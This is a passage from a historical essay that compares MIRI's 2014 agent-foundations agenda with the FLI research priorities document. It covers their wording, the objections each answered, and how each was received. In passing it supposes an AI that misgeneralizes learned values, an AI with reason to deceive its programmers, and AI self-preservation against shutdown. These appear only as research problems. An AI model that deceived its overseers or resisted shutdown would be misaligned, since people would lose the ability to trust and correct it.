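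Soares and Fallenstein expected machines to learn values from examples, as programs learn to recognize cats, and described how this could fail. If trainers label many scenes of happy people "good" and many scenes of suffering people "bad", the simplest rule that fits may be that people value human-shaped objects that look happy. A machine could follow that rule by building cheerful puppets. It could not discover the mistake from the examples, because every happy-looking figure in them was a real person. Soares and Fallenstein wanted the machine to notice such gaps and ask about the ones that matter. For instance, it should ask whether the people have to be real, but need not ask whether there has to be a breeze.

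Soares and Fallenstein also chose their topics on the opposite principle from Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, who showed researchers how work they already did could contribute. Verification comes first on both of the priorities document's lists. Soares and Fallenstein called it "absolutely crucial" but left it out because plenty of researchers were already working on it. They wanted concrete problems that few people studied, that were specific to alignment and that people could not safely hand over to machines. An intelligent machine with almost any goal would have a reason to improve its own vision, so it could help with computer vision research, but a machine with a reason to deceive its programmers could not be trusted to work out how to make machines honest.

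Both agendas quote the sentence in which Weld and Etzioni predicted in 1994 that "society will reject autonomous agents" unless researchers can make them safe. The priorities document uses it to introduce the computer science, where it implies that safety is good for the field. Soares and Fallenstein worry about "the opposite problem", that society will accept unsafe systems.

### MIRI's case for starting early

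MIRI used an analogy to chess to answer the objection that advanced AI was too far off. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play chess, because a move, unlike a step in a calculation, does not follow necessarily from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches a branching tree of every possible move and reply. No computer could search the whole tree, but programmers now knew what their shortcuts should approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar description of general intelligence, which they thought would be useful whether advanced machines were ten years away or a hundred.

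The comparison with Shannon's work on chess is a better reply to Andrew Ng than the insurance argument, because it explains what researchers could do before the machines exist. Its weakness is that Shannon had the complete rules of chess to start from, while nobody has such rules for the world. Soares and Fallenstein admitted that engineers might build very capable systems from methods they did not understand, without waiting for a theory. Developers of language models have since largely done this, though that does not show that MIRI's theory would have helped them.

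The revised agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), keeps the original's report number, 2014–8, but changes some of its wording. Its forecast that machines will outthink people now begins "If progress in artificial intelligence continues unabated", which is a little more cautious than the original's "it seems clear". The explanation of why MIRI chose these problems moves from near the end to the second page. In the first version, Soares and Fallenstein had suggested that waiting reflected a "cognitive bias surrounding the fear of wasted effort". They removed this remark about their critics and conceded that early work might turn out to be irrelevant, but argued that making no preparations was riskier. In the abstract of the book version, Soares and Fallenstein (2017) add that machines able to outthink people "may be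 decades away".

In a July 2016 update to *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), MIRI said the agenda's new title would help people distinguish it from a second agenda, on advanced machine learning, which MIRI planned to pursue in parallel. The new title also looks like another concession, since it replaces "Superintelligence" with "Machine Intelligence". However, the revised text still calls for work on "superintelligence alignment", and a companion bibliography listed on MIRI's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* page kept the old title.

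The second agenda probably did more to accommodate mainstream researchers. Taylor (2016) listed eight research areas and noted that many were already attracting interest from the wider machine learning community, whereas MIRI had originally looked for subjects that were not attracting such interest.

### Which objections did the authors have in mind?

Some of these choices answer an objection that the authors mention. For others, the only evidence is that the wording suits an objection they probably knew about.

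| Wording | Objection it could answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The "anti-AI" passage | The agenda is hostile to AI | Documented: the authors mention the charge |
| "Non-negligible probability" | The danger is too distant | Documented: they argue against dismissing the chance, but name no critic |
| Short-term research first, under shared headings | The subject is science fiction | Inferred from what Russell said in 2014 |
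| Specific topics with about 95 references | There is nothing technical to work on | Inferred from what Russell said in 2014 |
| The quotation from the AAAI panel | Only people outside the field want this research | Inferred |
| The clause about background values | A machine could just follow the law | Inferred, on weak evidence |
| MIRI's "Why Start Now?" | The danger is too distant | Documented: Soares and Fallenstein admit that the work "may seem premature" |
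| MIRI's defense of its mathematical topics | They are ordinary AI theory, not alignment | Documented: they report that some people think so |
| MIRI's new title | None | Documented: MIRI wanted to tell two agendas apart |

Russell's remarks to GiveWell make the inferences about science fiction and technical content fairly strong. He had called the lack of a framework the main obstacle, and eleven months later he signed a letter that ends with the promise of "concrete research directions that can be pursued today". But research agendas normally list topics with references, so that format may not have been a response to objections.

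The acknowledgments thank Dietterich, Horvitz, Selman, Rossi and thirteen others, including the head of MIRI, for feedback, but do not record what anyone suggested. The short-term section on control discusses how a vehicle should return control to its driver. This is close to shared autonomy, one of the five risks Dietterich and Horvitz listed that October. Either man might have proposed the topic or picked it up from the document. Neither Russell nor Tegmark seems to have published an explanation of why particular sentences changed.

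The mild wording was at least deliberate, since both men had signed a 2014 newspaper article questioning whether people could control AI at all, and Russell had been just as direct on Edge.

### What the mild wording gained and cost

The broad agenda attracted people who had no interest in superintelligence. Stop Killer Robots welcomed the letter and was pleased that the agenda covered autonomous weapons. Oren Etzioni and Dan Weld, whose 1994 warning the agenda quotes, signed the letter.

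FLI's blunter letter of March 2023 was less well received by some of the researchers it cited. It called on laboratories to stop developing systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 1,800 people signed within days, but Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* (2023) reported that four experts were concerned about the use of their work. The comparison with the 2015 letter is imperfect, because that letter called only for more research, whereas a call for a pause would have been controversial even if mildly worded.

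One drawback was that alignment became easy to overlook. The document covers 17 topics, from labor markets to long-term control. Value alignment gets a single paragraph under one of them, though the material on shutdown is closely related. A researcher could follow the agenda for a whole career without working on either subject. FLI's first grants were similarly broad, and 13 percent of the money went to value alignment in the strict sense.

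The four headings also separate two points in Russell's argument. On Edge he had put wrong goals and self-preservation side by side, because the danger comes from the combination. The priorities document places wrong goals under validity and self-preservation under control, with a section on security in between. It connects them only briefly, in suggesting that a system be contained if neither problem has been solved, so even a careful reader could miss the reason for concern.

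The wording of the agendas may have been more cautious than necessary. Most of the machine learning researchers who read Russell's Edge version of the argument in the 2016 survey called the problem at least moderately important. But they answered in confidence, more than a year after the letter had made the subject more respectable, and signing something in public takes more nerve. The result doesn't show that a plainer document would have attracted the same signers, but it suggests that most researchers could read the full argument without dismissing it.
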